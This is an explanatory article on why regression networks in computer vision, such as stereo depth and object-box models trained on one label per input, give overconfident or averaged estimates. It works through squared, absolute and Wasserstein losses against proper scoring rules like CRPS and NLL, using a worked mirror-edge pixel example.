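# Overconfident probability estimates from regression networks trained on single labels

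## What a regression network reports and what its labels leave out

Regression means estimating a continuous quantity, such as a distance or an angle, from an observation. In computer vision, the observation is an image and the estimator is usually a deep neural network, a function with millions of adjustable parameters. Engineers train the network on images, each paired with its correct value (the label). A loss function measures how badly the network's output fits the label, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

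This recipe assumes that each input has one correct value, which is false for many images. A pixel on the outline of a car may show the car or the road behind it, and the box around a half-hidden pedestrian could plausibly end in several places. The label still holds only one value, and a network trained on such labels can produce estimates that are far more confident than its errors justify.

### Three tasks

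In stereo matching, two cameras side by side photograph the same scene. Software aligns the two images so that every point appears in the same row of both, shifted sideways by a number of pixels called the disparity. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so if 80 pixels means 5 metres for a given pair of cameras, 20 pixels means 20 metres. Tosi, Bartolomei and Poggi (2024), in *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties*, describe the task as a fundamental problem for nearly half a century, with uses in driving, robotics and augmented reality. The network has to estimate a disparity for every pixel, so one pair of images involves hundreds of thousands of regression problems.

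Horizon detection requires only two numbers per photograph, the slope and offset of the horizon line. Xiong, Jonnarth and colleagues (2023) study this task in *Hinge-Wasserstein*, using about 100,000 training photographs. Structure from motion, a technique that reconstructs camera positions from overlapping pictures, provides the labels. Low exposure, motion blur and objects blocking the view often make the horizon line hard to locate.

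Object detection involves both classification, to name the object, and regression, to predict the four numbers that define a box around it. In *Bounding Box Regression with Uncertainty for Accurate Object Detection*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2018) use the positions of the box's four sides as those numbers.

### Why one image can support several values

Edge pixels in stereo images are the clearest example of an ambiguous target. A pixel covers a small patch of the scene, and when that patch crosses an object's outline, the sensor adds up light from both surfaces. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Cross-Entropy Loss for Stereo Matching* that the depth of such a pixel is inherently ambiguous. On a large synthetic dataset, they found that PSMNet, a popular baseline stereo network, missed the true disparity by more than 3 pixels at 25.59% of edge pixels, compared with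 3.17% of all others. Edges are also hard for other reasons, such as one camera often seeing background that the object hides from the other, so the gap doesn't measure ambiguity alone.

Things thinner than a pixel, such as hair and grass, are a worse case, because an ordinary disparity map has only one number per pixel. *Spring* (Mehl, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) turned an animated film into a stereo benchmark and computed the true disparities at double resolution, which gives four values per pixel. Its scoring compares each estimate with the closest of the four, so an estimate that matches either the hair or the background gets a low error, while a blend of the two gets a larger one. Even under this lenient rule, four stereo networks that had not trained on the film were off by more than 1 pixel at 33 to 42% of the finely detailed pixels, compared with 14 to 23% elsewhere. Few datasets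 provide even four values per pixel, and four values are still far from a full distribution.

A camera ray through a window meets the pane and then the wall behind it, and both depths are correct. *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (2025) counts a new layer wherever the ray passes from one medium to another, such as from air to water. Wen and Deng (2026) point out in *SeeGroup* that most methods still choose one surface as the target, either the glass or whatever lies behind it. The only real-world benchmark they know of with labels for several layers has 1,500 images, and its labels give the order of points in depth, not their distances. Their network predicts how many surfaces to expect near each depth, so its curve adds up to the number of layers instead of to one. Glass is therefore a borderline case for this subject, because probabilities of 0.7 for the pane and 0.3 for the wall would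 misdescribe a pixel that shows both.

Boxes become ambiguous mostly through occlusion. In one photograph that He and colleagues reproduce, a tree covers the left end of a train, so the correct position for that side of the box is unclear. *Generalized Focal Loss* (2020), whose detector predicts a distribution for each side of a box, shows a clearer case, an umbrella with a heavily occluded handle. The predicted distribution has two peaks, one for a box that includes the handle and one for a box that leaves it out, but the human label can match only one of them.

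### The full distribution and the single label

Labeling every image many times would capture the spread of answers that a single label leaves out, but Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2021) call this impractical in *f-Cal*. On KITTI 2015, a driving benchmark with disparities from laser scans, only about 30% of pixels have even one valid label, according to Xu and colleagues.

Unlimited relabelling would reveal the full ground-truth distribution p\*(*y* | *x*), the true probability of every possible value *y* given the image *x*. Real datasets almost always contain only point labels, one value per input, and researchers interpret these in two ways. *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (2021) treats the training labels as samples from the true distribution, so each label is evidence about p\*. Xiong and colleagues note that one can also interpret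 the label as a Dirac impulse, a distribution with all of its probability on a single value. The label then stands in for p\* and implies complete certainty. It matters a good deal which interpretation is built into a loss function.

For example, Xiong and colleagues' network gives a pixel at the edge of a car's mirror a disparity of 20 pixels with probability 0.7 and 80 pixels with probability 0.3. If these are the true probabilities, then with the cameras described above, the pixel shows something 20 metres away with probability 0.7 and something 5 metres away with probability 0.3.

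Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pixels of this kind, about 700 labeled 20 and about 300 labeled 80. Each label records only one of the two possible values, but together the labels have the right frequencies, which a network that treats the 1,000 pixels as alike could in principle learn.

That argument holds only if the labels are random draws. Xiong and colleagues at one point describe the usual label as the most likely value only. If labelling always recorded the most likely value, all 1,000 labels would be 20, and no loss function could recover an 80 that never appears in the data. Random draws seem the better description for an edge pixel, since whether a laser pulse lands on the mirror or passes it is mostly chance. Human annotators who follow a house rule about hidden handles probably come closer to always recording the most likely value.

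### Four kinds of output

Users can see a network's uncertainty only if the output includes it. The simplest output is a single number, which for the mirror pixel might be 20, 80 or something in between, with no indication of doubt. Many stereo networks compute a probability for every candidate disparity but, as Tosi and colleagues explain, return only the mean. Ordinary detection boxes are also given as single numbers, one for each of four coordinates, and *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (2025) still describes fixed coordinates as the traditional representation. *The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (2019), a competition that scored detectors on their uncertainty, treated such boxes as distributions with zero spread, which typically resulted in a heavy penalty for overconfidence.

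A second option is to report a mean and a variance. The detector in He et al. outputs a Gaussian (a bell curve) for each side of the bounding box, with a standard deviation that shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more certain. For the mirror pixel, the mean is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 and the variance is 0.7 × (20 − 38)² + 0.3 × (80 − 38)² = 756, so the standard deviation is about 27.5 pixels. A Gaussian with this mean and variance has the correct spread, but it peaks at 38, where there is no surface, and it puts about 8% of its probability on negative disparities, which would place the point beyond infinity.

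Bin-based regression avoids this by dividing the range of values into bins and predicting a probability for each one. For stereo, Xiong and colleagues use 96 bins of 2 pixels each, which cover disparities from 0 to 192. The mirror pixel then gets 0.7 in the bin containing 20, 0.3 in the bin containing 80, and 0 in the rest. Nobody has to choose the number of peaks in advance. Binning loses resolution, but the stereo network recovers some of it by also predicting an offset within each bin.

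The last kind of output is a mixture of peaks, which is a weighted sum of a few simple curves. The network predicts the weight, centre and width of each curve. SMD-Nets, a stereo method that Tosi and colleagues describe as pioneering, uses two peaks, one for the foreground and one for the background. It returns the position of the taller one. The mirror pixel needs weights of 0.7 and 0.3, with centres at 20 and 80. Two peaks suit a clean edge, but a pixel in a hedge may need more.

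Bins and mixtures allow a network to express the right distribution, but they don't ensure that it will. A network with 96 bins can still put 0.99 of the probability in one of them.

### Calibration, sharpness and overconfidence

The probabilities that a network assigns to the possible values form its predictive distribution. Calibration is agreement between these probabilities and observed frequencies. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) also include the accuracy of the predictions in their definition. In the thought experiment of Bhatt and colleagues, many people label the same image, and the network is calibrated if the spread of their labels matches its predictive distribution. This test is impossible with only one label per image, so researchers pool the labels of many inputs.

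Suppose a network gives each of 1,000 pixels a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true disparity with probability 0.9. If about 900 of the intervals contain the true value, the stated probability is accurate. If only 600 do, the coverage is 60% and the network is overconfident, because its intervals are too narrow for the errors it makes. Coverage well above 90% would mean the network is underconfident.

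A network can inflate its coverage by predicting wide intervals. An interval from 0 to 192 contains every disparity the stereo network above can produce, but it is useless. Coverage therefore has to be read together with sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictive distribution is. Sharpness depends only on the prediction and not on the label, so it is useful only if the network is also calibrated.

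Wibbeke and colleagues mention a further weakness of pooling, which is that good average coverage does not imply good coverage at each point. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 pixels lie on smooth surfaces and 50 lie on edges. If the intervals contain the truth at 874 of the pixels on smooth surfaces and 26 of those on edges, overall coverage is exactly the nominal 90%, but coverage at the edges is only 52%.

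Overconfidence takes a slightly different form at the mirror pixel, where a network might give 20 pixels a probability of 0.99. Its best guess is fine, since 20 is the most likely value, and an accuracy test would reveal little wrong. But over many such pixels, 20 is right only 70% of the time, and a "90%" interval from 18 to 22 covers the true value just as often. A correct 90% interval has to include both peaks. The same fault appears in detectors. Bhatt and colleagues show a conventionally trained network drawing small error ellipses around the corners of partly visible cars.

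### Uncertainty in the image and uncertainty in the model

Researchers divide uncertainty by its source into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) link the growing attention to this division to practical applications and their safety requirements. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the observation itself. The mirror pixel would still mix two surfaces even if the network had another million training images. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or limited knowledge of the right model. It tends to shrink as data accumulates and is typically large for inputs unlike anything in the training set.

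Aleatoric uncertainty usually varies from one input to the next. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) explains that in depth estimation, images with rich texture and clear vanishing lines tend to give confident predictions, while blank surfaces should give uncertain ones. Aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the observation, since a camera with twice the resolution might split the mirror pixel into one pixel of mirror and one of road.

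*Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) compares aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a single detector. The aleatoric variance that the network predicted for a box's width and height rose strongly with the share of the object that was hidden, while the epistemic variance showed no correlation with that share. Part of the effect may come from scatter in the labels, because the labelling rule required annotators to estimate the full extent of hidden objects. That hardly matters here, since a well-calibrated network should reproduce such scatter.

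The missing-label problem mainly concerns aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty matters where pixels like the one on the mirror are too rare for their labels to give reliable frequencies. More data helps with that, but not with a loss that pushes the network towards one answer however many examples it gets. This is one reason to concentrate on aleatoric uncertainty. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) gives another, which is that more data cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, so it remains in the large-data settings common in vision.

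A network trained on single labels may be able to learn probabilities that match the frequencies, since the collection of labels contains those frequencies and the umbrella detector did produce two peaks. But Xiong and colleagues found severe overconfidence when they trained networks with traditional losses and without full distributions. Are single labels enough, and which losses prevent a network from learning these probabilities?

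## How squared and absolute error average over competing answers

Squared error (L2) and absolute error (L1) are the standard losses for regression. Both compare one predicted number with one label. When near-identical inputs have different labels, as the 1,000 mirror pixels do, no single prediction can match them all, so training moves the network towards the number with the lowest average loss. That number is the mean of the labels for squared error and the median for absolute error.

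### Mean and median

Imran, Liu and Morris (2021), in *Depth Completion with Twin Surface Extrapolation at Occlusion Boundaries*, calculate the expected loss for a pixel with several possible depths. (Depth completion fills in a dense depth image from a few laser measurements.) If the true depth is *y*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ, and predicting *a* gives a loss of L(*a* − *y*ᵢ) when *y*ᵢ is true, the expected loss is the sum of *p*ᵢ L(*a* − *y*ᵢ) over the possible depths. A network trained on representative data should predict a value close to the *a* that minimizes this sum.

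For squared error, the sum equals (*a* − mean)² + variance. The variance doesn't depend on *a*, so the best prediction is the mean. At the mirror pixel, the expected loss is (*a* − 38)² + 756, which is 756 for a prediction of 38, 1,080 for 20 and 2,520 for 80. None of the 1,000 labels has a disparity of 38, which corresponds to a depth of 10.5 metres, in the empty air between the mirror at 5 metres and the road at 20. Predicting a value between several modes (the competing likely answers), where the truth is unlikely to lie, is called mean collapse.

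With absolute error, by contrast, the best prediction is 20. Raising a prediction between 20 and 80 by one pixel moves it further from 20, which adds 0.7 to the expected loss, and closer to 80, which subtracts 0.3. The expected loss therefore rises by 0.4 per pixel, from 18 at a prediction of 20 to 25.2 at 38 and 42 at 80. In general, the expected absolute error is lowest at the median, the point with half of the probability on each side.

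This also applies outside images. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* describes squared error as the most popular scoring function in academia. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains that conflict forecasters have an incentive to report the mean if they expect to be scored on squared error, and the median if they expect absolute error.

So an ideal L1 network puts the mirror pixel on a real surface, which is an improvement. It is still wrong by 60 pixels in 30% of cases. It also becomes unstable as the odds approach even:

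| Probability of 20 px | Probability of 80 px | Best prediction under L2 | Best prediction under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 38 | 20 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 49.4 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | anything from 20 to 80 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 50.6 | 80 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 62 | 80 |

At exactly even odds, every prediction from 20 to 80 has an expected absolute error of 30. Imran, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Depth Coefficients for Depth Completion*, concluded from this case that squared error favours in-between depths, while absolute error merely fails to penalize them. Just off even odds, there is a single best answer, but its expected error is only slightly lower. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the expected error is 29.4 at the optimum of 20 and 30 at the midpoint. If 1,000 labels are split this way, moving 20 of them from one surface to the other shifts the optimum by 60 pixels, and random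 sampling alone easily produces a change of that size.

In the 2021 paper, Imran and colleagues use this sensitivity by weighting the absolute error by γ for overestimates of depth and by 1/γ for underestimates. The optimum is then the nearer surface whenever γ exceeds the square root of the background probability divided by the foreground probability, which for the mirror pixel is √(0.7/0.3), or about 1.53. Swapping the two weights gives the farther surface. Their network predicts both depths, and a third output, trained with plain absolute error, chooses between them. That choice switches at a probability of 0.5, as in the table.

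The prediction that minimises squared error also depends on which quantity the network regresses. A network that regresses disparity should put the mirror pixel at 38 pixels, or 10.5 metres. One that regresses depth directly should put it at 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 15.5 metres, and one that regresses the logarithm of depth at about 13.2 metres. The median is 20 metres in all three cases, because changing the quantity doesn't change which values lie on either side of it.

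Engineers often combine the two losses. Smooth L1, a common choice for stereo, is quadratic for errors below one pixel and linear above. Its optimum for the mirror pixel is 20.4, almost the median. The inverse Huber or berHu loss, one of the depth losses that *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) surveys, is linear for small errors and quadratic for large ones. If the switch comes anywhere below 18 pixels, both competing answers fall in the quadratic part and the optimum is back at 38. The optimum depends on the shape of the loss at errors about as large as the distance between the surfaces.

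### The bell curve that the loss takes for granted

Both losses also have a probabilistic reading. Suppose a network's output *a* is the centre of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the density given to the observed label *y*, is

(*y* − *a*)² / 2σ² + log σ + a constant.

If σ is the same for every pixel, only the first term depends on the network, and minimising it is the same as minimising squared error. Imran and colleagues give this as one reason squared error is popular. Absolute error follows in the same way from a Laplacian, a distribution with a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its negative log-likelihood is |*y* − *a*| / *b* + log 2*b*, where *b* is the width. *Modeling Depth Ambiguity* (Bian, Xu and Gao, 2026) derives both results for current depth networks.

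A network trained this way has a predictive distribution only in a formal sense. The distribution has one peak and a constant width σ, which doesn't have to be chosen for training because the best *a* is the same for every σ. To add error bars afterwards, an engineer can estimate a single σ from the average squared error. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pixels lie on smooth surfaces and have a standard deviation of 1 pixel, and the other 50 are like the mirror pixel. The average squared error of an ideal L2 network is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 756 = 38.75, so σ is about 6.2 pixels. This is about six times the actual standard deviation on the smooth surfaces. At the mirror pixel, the interval of one σ either side of the prediction runs from 31.8 to 44.2 and contains neither 20 nor 80.

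### Good coverage around the wrong value

An obvious remedy is to let the network predict σ for each pixel. The loss then needs the log σ term, because without it the network could lower its loss by making every σ huge. For the mirror pixel, the best choice is the Gaussian from the previous section, with a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 27.5 pixels.

This Gaussian does quite well in a coverage test. The interval within one standard deviation of the mean runs from 10.5 to 65.5, which contains 20 but not 80, so it covers 70% of the true values, close to the 68% expected for a Gaussian. Anyone who checked only this number would call the network calibrated, even though the value it predicts as most likely, 38, never occurs.

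The close match is partly luck. With odds of 90 to 10, the same kind of interval would cover 90%, which is too much coverage and wouldn't suggest overconfidence either. The fault does show at other levels. The nominal 40% interval, from 23.6 to 52.4, covers none of the true values, while the 90% interval covers all of them. The learned σ is a useful warning that something is uncertain at this pixel, but it can't move the estimate onto a surface. *SMD-Nets* (Tosi, Liao and colleagues, 2021) notes that a Gaussian or Laplacian output exposes the uncertainty but doesn't solve the problem of blurred edges.

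A Laplacian with a learned width fails in another way. For any centre, the best width is the average absolute error around it, so the best centre is still the median. At the mirror pixel this gives a centre of 20 and a width of 18. The 90% interval ends at 61 pixels, so it misses the mirror and covers only 70%. Depth Anything 3 and VGGT, two large current models that estimate depth from ordinary photographs, use a loss of this type. According to Bian and colleagues, they predict a confidence *C* along with each depth and minimise *C* × |error| − α log *C*, where α is a positive constant. If *C* = α/*b*, where *b* is the width, this is the Laplacian negative log-likelihood up to scaling and a constant.

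### Soft-argmax

Stereo networks that reduce their disparity probabilities to a mean do so with an operation that Kendall, Martirosyan and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Learning of Geometry and Context for Deep Stereo Regression*, brought to stereo. Their network gives each candidate disparity *d* a cost, which is low where the two images match. Simply picking the lowest cost has two drawbacks. It yields only whole-pixel disparities, and it isn't differentiable, so training can't send corrections back through it. Kendall and colleagues instead turned the costs into probabilities,

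*p*(*d*) = exp(−cost of *d*) / sum of exp(−cost) over all candidates,

and returned the sum of *d* × *p*(*d*). They called this soft argmin; with matching scores in place of costs, the usual name is soft-argmax. In spite of the name, the result is the mean, so even with exactly the right probabilities for the mirror pixel, soft-argmax returns 38.

Kendall and colleagues, who invented the operation, write that it returns "a weighted average of all modes". They relied on the network to learn distributions with mostly one peak, which it can do by scaling up its costs to concentrate the probabilities.

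They trained the network with absolute error between this mean and the label, so the loss depends on the distribution only through its mean. If the label is 20, a distribution with half its probability at 10 and half at 30 has zero loss, as does one with everything at 20. *The Sampling-Gaussian for stereo matching* (2024) accordingly describes the shape of the distribution as unconstrained, though it adds that larger networks partly overcome this by generalizing better. Garg, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein Distances for Stereo Disparity Estimation*, also criticize this lack of supervision. In their example, a 40% chance of 10 pixels and a 60% chance of 20 doesn't mean the disparity should be 16.

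At ambiguous pixels the loss does constrain the distribution, but pushes it away from the correct probabilities. Those probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, give a mean of 38 and an expected absolute error of 25.2. Putting all the probability on 20 lowers the expected error to 18, even though 20 is correct only 70% of the time.

Raising the score of a disparity *d* changes the mean by *p*(*d*) × (*d* − mean) per unit. For the peak at 80 this is 0.3 × 42 = 12.6, and for the peak at 20 it is 0.7 × (−18) = −12.6. Under absolute error, every label of 20 therefore moves probability from the upper peak to the lower one, and every label of 80 moves it back just as strongly. The upper peak shrinks because 700 labels are 20 and only 300 are 80. The steps shrink too, because their size is 60 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability left at 80. When *p* has fallen to 0.05, the steps are less than a quarter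 of their original size and the mean is still 23 pixels, which puts the point at 17.4 metres, well in front of the road. This calculation is simplified, since real networks share their parameters among all pixels, but it shows how absolute error can produce both false certainty and leftover averaging.

Measurements on trained networks are consistent with the sketch. Xu and colleagues report that cross-entropy, a loss applied to the probabilities themselves, often leads to more peaks than L1. The earlier *On the Over-Smoothing Problem of CNN Based Disparity Estimation* (Chen, Chen and Cheng, 2019) counted the peaks inside PSMNet, the baseline network. The simpler of PSMNet's two versions had two peaks at 12.3% of edge pixels, compared with 2.7% of all pixels.

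Chen and colleagues then changed only the decoding of the trained networks. Their method finds the most probable disparity, moves outward on both sides until the probability stops falling, and averages only within that peak. On the synthetic dataset Scene Flow, the share of edge pixels off by more than 3 pixels fell from 9.40% to 4.17% for the larger version of PSMNet. Large edge errors also fell by about half in the other three networks they tested. They compared each estimate with the closest true disparity in a 5 × 5 patch, so a slightly displaced edge counts as correct but a blend of two surfaces doesn't. On real street scenes from KITTI the drop was much smaller, from 7.82% to 6.99%.

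So in the synthetic scenes, roughly half of these errors came from the final average, not from the probabilities behind it. But choosing one peak risks choosing the wrong one. Xu and colleagues point out that the highest bin may not belong to the most probable surface. A surface with a total probability of 0.6 spread evenly over six bins has 0.1 in each, while one with 0.4 spread evenly over two bins has 0.2 in each, so the less probable surface contains the highest bin.

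### Why L1 networks still produce flying points

Averaged disparities are easiest to see in three dimensions. When software converts a depth map into a 3D point cloud, the averaged values become "flying points", which are spurious points in the empty space between a foreground and a background surface. Seen from above, they form ramps between the two surfaces, for example from a car to the wall behind it.

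Flying points remain common. *Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (Jiang, 2026) compared current depth estimators on ten indoor scenes with precise ground truth. Jiang works for NODAR, which sells stereo vision systems. The benchmark counts an edge point as flying if it lies more than 5% behind the nearest true surface in its neighbourhood and more than 5% in front of the farthest. Between 17 and 46% of edge points were flying in networks that use a single image, compared with between 2 and 9% in learned stereo networks. A classical matching algorithm running at full resolution had the lowest rate, 1.1%. It picks the best match at each pixel and discards ambiguous ones, so it returned only 45% of the edge pixels.

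The single-image figures probably include some ordinary error, since a foreground point placed 6% too far away also counts as flying. But MoGe-2-L, which had the highest share of flying points, also had the most accurate overall shapes of the single-image models. Edge pixels made up only 1.7% of those scored, and Jiang estimates that the model's flying points added less than 0.1 percentage points to its average relative error. Predicting a depth between the competing answers can even improve a network's root-mean-square error, which Imran and colleagues describe as the preferred measure for ranking depth completion methods, because squared error is lowest at the mean.

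Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-Perfect Visual Geometry Estimation*, attribute flying points to a "mean-prediction bias". They say models such as Depth Anything and VGGT predict average depths at edges because this minimises the regression loss. This common explanation is right for squared error, but VGGT minimises a weighted absolute error, whose optimum is the median. With only two possible surfaces, the median lies on one of them unless the odds are exactly even. An ideal L1 network would therefore almost never produce a flying point, so the cause must be how real networks fall short of the ideal.

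One cause is that neural networks are smooth function approximators and so interpolate across object boundaries, as Tosi and colleagues argue in the *SMD-Nets* paper. Along a row of pixels that runs from the road onto the mirror, the probability of the mirror climbs from 0 to 1 over a few pixels. The ideal output under squared error climbs with it from 20 to 80, while the ideal output under absolute error jumps from 20 to 80 where the probability passes one half. A smooth function can't jump, so the network forms a ramp anyway, and every pixel on the ramp becomes a flying point. This also helps explain why stereo networks that output a disparity directly, without soft-argmax, blur edges too, as Tosi and colleagues note in their survey. In depth completion, the blending can begin in the first layer, where a smoothing filter applied to sparse depth values mixes foreground and background, as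 Imran and colleagues showed in 2019.

The jump also happens where the expected loss varies least with the prediction. Near even odds, the midpoint's expected loss is only slightly above the minimum, as the table's middle rows imply, so training does little to move the prediction away from it.

Bian and colleagues add an explanation based on training. A network with a single depth output uses one number to represent both which surface the pixel belongs to and how far away that surface is. To correct a wrong choice of surface, training has to move the prediction across the gap between the surfaces. The gradient of absolute error is the same size at any distance from the label, and labels from opposite surfaces give gradients in opposite directions. With odds of 51 to 49, the net gradient is only 2% of the gradient at an unambiguous pixel. A learned width weakens it further, because the gradient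 is divided by *b*. If *b* is 30 pixels at the edge and 1 pixel on a wall, each edge label has a thirtieth of the effect. A prediction can easily still be in the gap when training stops. On a new image the network also has to estimate the odds, and an uncertain estimate again tends to produce a depth between the two surfaces.

Their experiments suggest that switching from squared error (L2) to absolute error (L1) helps only a little. They fine-tuned versions of Depth Anything 3 on the same data and measured the distance from each predicted edge point to the nearest true point. On the indoor dataset NRGBD, a version with several depth outputs was off by 56 millimetres when trained with squared error and 50 when trained with absolute error. On a second dataset, the figures were 46.5 and 39. The squared-error version also had an extra term in its loss, so the difference may not come entirely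 from the switch. A mixture output, which keeps the candidate depths separate, reduced the NRGBD figure to 25.

In the same paper, Bian and colleagues made the images more ambiguous without changing the scene by shrinking each picture and enlarging it again, which blurs the edges. The more they blurred the input, the further the single-depth networks fell behind the mixture version. Their explanation is that a single-depth network places an uncertain pixel between the surfaces, while the mixture version at worst places it on the wrong one.

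## Why the plain Wasserstein loss rewards certainty in one answer

Soft-argmax networks learn their disparity probabilities indirectly, because the loss depends only on the mean. One improvement is to compare the whole predicted distribution with the label. Researchers, including Garg and colleagues, have often used the Wasserstein distance for this in networks that predict bins. It is a sensible way to compare two full distributions, but when each input has only one label, a network minimises it by putting all of its probability in a single bin, whatever the true probabilities are.

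### The distance and its appeal

The Wasserstein distance W1 between two distributions is the smallest total of probability mass times distance moved that turns one into the other. Suppose a network puts all its probability on 20 pixels, while the true distribution for the mirror pixel is 0.7 at 20 and 0.3 at 80. Then 0.3 of the probability has to move 60 pixels, so W1 is 0.3 × 60 = 18.

For values on a line, a formula replaces the search for the cheapest way to move the sand. Let F(*t*) be the predicted probability that the disparity is *t* or less, and G(*t*) the same for the target. The amount of sand that has to cross the point *t* is |F(*t*) − G(*t*)|, and adding this up over all *t* gives

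W1 = ∫ |F(*t*) − G(*t*)| d*t*.

For bins, the integral becomes the sum of the gaps between F and G, multiplied by the bin width. In the example, F is 1 and G is 0.7 everywhere between 20 and 80, so the distance is again 0.3 × 60 = 18 pixels.

W1 is attractive because it penalizes a near miss less than a far one. Suppose the label is 20 pixels and two networks each give it a probability of 0.1. The first puts the remaining 0.9 at 22 pixels and the second puts it at 80. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for bins is the same as cross-entropy, depends only on the 0.1, so it is 2.3 for both networks. W1 is 1.8 for the first and 54 for the second. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) objects that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the distance between distributions that underlies NLL, cannot reward a model that "gets it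 almost right".

Another reason Garg and colleagues used W1 is that their network shifts each candidate disparity by a predicted offset, so the predicted and true distributions may have no values in common. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is then infinite, while W1 stays finite and shrinks as the predicted values approach the true one.

### One label at a time

When the target is a single label *y*, all the sand has to end up at *y*, so there is only one way to move it. If the network gives the value *k* a probability of *p*ₖ, the distance is

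W1 = sum of *p*ₖ × |*k* − *y*|,

which is the expected distance from the prediction to the label. Garg and colleagues train on this formula. *Fine-Tuning a Time Series Foundation Model with Wasserstein Loss* (2024) uses it for forecasts spread over 4,094 grid cells, and notes that for a single predicted number it reduces to absolute error.

Let *c*ₖ be the average distance from bin *k* to the labels. Averaged over many labels, the loss is the sum of *p*ₖ × *c*ₖ, which is an average of the *c*ₖ weighted by the network's probabilities. An average can't be lower than its smallest member, so the network minimizes the expected loss by putting all the weight on the bin with the lowest *c*ₖ. The *c*ₖ are the expected absolute errors from the previous section, and the lowest one is at the median.

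At the mirror pixel, *c* is 18 for 20 pixels and 42 for 80. The truthful report of 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 42 = 25.2. A spike at 20, which gives the mirror zero probability, has a loss of 18. Each percentage point of probability that the network moves from 80 to 20 lowers the loss by 0.24, until none is left at 80. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because a million labels would give the same two values of *c* as the 1,000 do.

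Against the full ground-truth distribution, the same distance gives the right ranking. There the truthful report costs 0 and the spike costs 18.

Garg and colleagues also trained networks on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which multiplies mass by the square of the distance. The expected loss is then the expected squared error from the previous section, so the best report is a spike at the mean, 38, with an expected loss of 756, compared with 1,512 for the truthful report. To avoid averaging, their network returns its most probable disparity instead of the mean. With this loss, though, an ideal network's most probable disparity is also the mean, so it would report a depth of 10.5 metres, where there is only empty air, with complete certainty.

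W1 fixes one weakness of soft-argmax. When the label is 20, an even split between 10 and 30 has zero error under soft-argmax but a loss of 10 under W1. At the mirror pixel, however, the labels are only 20 and 80. If the predicted probability is also only at those two values, all of it lies at the label or on one side of it, so the expected distance to the label equals the distance from the mean to the label. W1 then equals the absolute error of soft-argmax and shrinks the second peak in exactly the same way.

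The collapse can also happen on a single surface. If the true disparity on a smooth wall follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, predicting that curve gives an expected W1 of about 1.13, while predicting a spike at its centre gives 0.80. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) give a simpler example in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*. If the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the correct distribution scores 1/3 and a spike at 1/2 scores 1/4. They conclude that the distance seems to encourage climate modellers to submit simulations with too little spread.

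### Proper scoring rules

W1, as used here, is not a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a loss *s*(F, *y*) to a predicted distribution F once the value *y* is known. If *y* comes from a distribution G, the rule is proper when no prediction has a lower expected loss than G, and strictly proper when every other prediction has a higher one. A forecaster who knows the odds should therefore have no reason to report anything else. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) present the same idea using rewards instead of losses in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the theory took shape in the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

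A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. One example is a rule that gives a loss of 1 when the most probable value is wrong and 0 otherwise. At the mirror pixel, every report that puts more probability on 20 than on 80 has an expected loss of 0.3. The true distribution therefore has the lowest possible expected loss, but so does a report that puts all its probability on 20.

Gneiting and Raftery name two strictly proper rules that matter for bins. One is NLL. The other is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which looks almost like W1 against a label but squares the gap:

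CRPS = ∫ (F(*t*) − 1[*t* ≥ *y*])² d*t*,

where the bracket is 1 from the label upwards and 0 below it. The table gives the expected losses at the mirror pixel for a network that splits its probability between 20 and 80.

| Probability given to 80 px | W1 against labels | W1 against the full distribution | CRPS against labels | NLL against labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (spike at 20) | 18 | 18 | 18 | infinite |
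| 0.1 | 20.4 | 12 | 15 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 (the truth) | 25.2 | 0 | 12.6 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 15 | 0.69 |
| 1 (spike at 80) | 42 | 42 | 42 | infinite |

On average, CRPS and NLL are lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, even though the network is trained on only one label at a time. CRPS also keeps W1's advantage of penalizing near misses less than far ones. For the two networks that missed a label of 20, CRPS is 1.6 for the near miss and 48.6 for the far one.

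Squaring the gap changes which prediction gives the lowest loss. At a threshold of 50 pixels, for example, the network predicts F(50), the probability that the disparity is 50 or less. The answer is yes (1) for 700 of the 1,000 labels and no (0) for the other 300. W1 applies absolute error to this prediction, which is lowest at the median answer, 1. CRPS applies squared error, which is lowest at the mean answer, 0.7. This is the true probability, so averaging is correct here even though it ruins a disparity estimate.

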